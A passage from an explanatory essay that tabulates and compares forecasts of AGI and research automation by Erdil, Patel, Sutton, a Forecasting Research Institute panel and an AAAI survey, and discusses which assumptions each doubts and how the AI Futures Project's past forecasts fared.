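| Erdil | November 2026 | The same explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
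| Patel | November 2026 | AI is at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Sutton | July 2026 | AGI | 5, 10 or even 20 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens this century |
| AAAI survey | Published March 2025 | Scaling current approaches produces AGI | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |

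Some of these answers are compatible. A person could agree with the AAAI majority that scaling would fail and still accept Patel's date, because Patel relies on automated researchers to invent what is missing. Erdil's two answers are also consistent, since someone who sees a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 can still expect slower progress until 2040.

Patel still doubts that the seventh assumption holds for today's models, which he has long criticized for not learning on the job. He changed his forecast dates because he now expects AI research to fix this soon. Erdil mainly doubts an assumption that Patel's argument adds to the seven, that better software can keep speeding up research without a matching increase in chips and data.

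Sutton appears to doubt the third and seventh assumptions, at least for language models. In the July talk that Hu (胡) reported, Sutton said a true AGI should learn while it runs, as a baby does, from its actions, observations and rewards. He expects W to be large because nobody can yet build the design he thinks is necessary.

The panel gave no reasons for its dates, so any explanation of them is a guess. Its question requires success in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so continued failure in just one would delay the answer by years. Someone who doubts that developers can build rewards for rare kinds of work, or that skills carry over to them, would therefore choose a late date. The panel also answered months before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and METR's assessment of Anthropic. The AAAI survey is even older. It recorded what researchers thought of scaling when the best time horizon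 was about an hour, so it is weak evidence of what they would say about the models of late 2026, which were trained with much more reinforcement learning.

The November forecasts of early dates are less independent than they look. Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment was the biggest single reason they changed their forecast, and Patel cites it as evidence that AI is already speeding up research. If nostalgebraist's explanation of Anthropic's acceleration is right, both forecasts lose some of their support.

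The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also been both too fast and too slow. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress in 2025 was only about 65% as fast as in the group's scenario *AI 2027*, a figure the group later raised to 75%. Then, less than three months before METR's assessment, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026.
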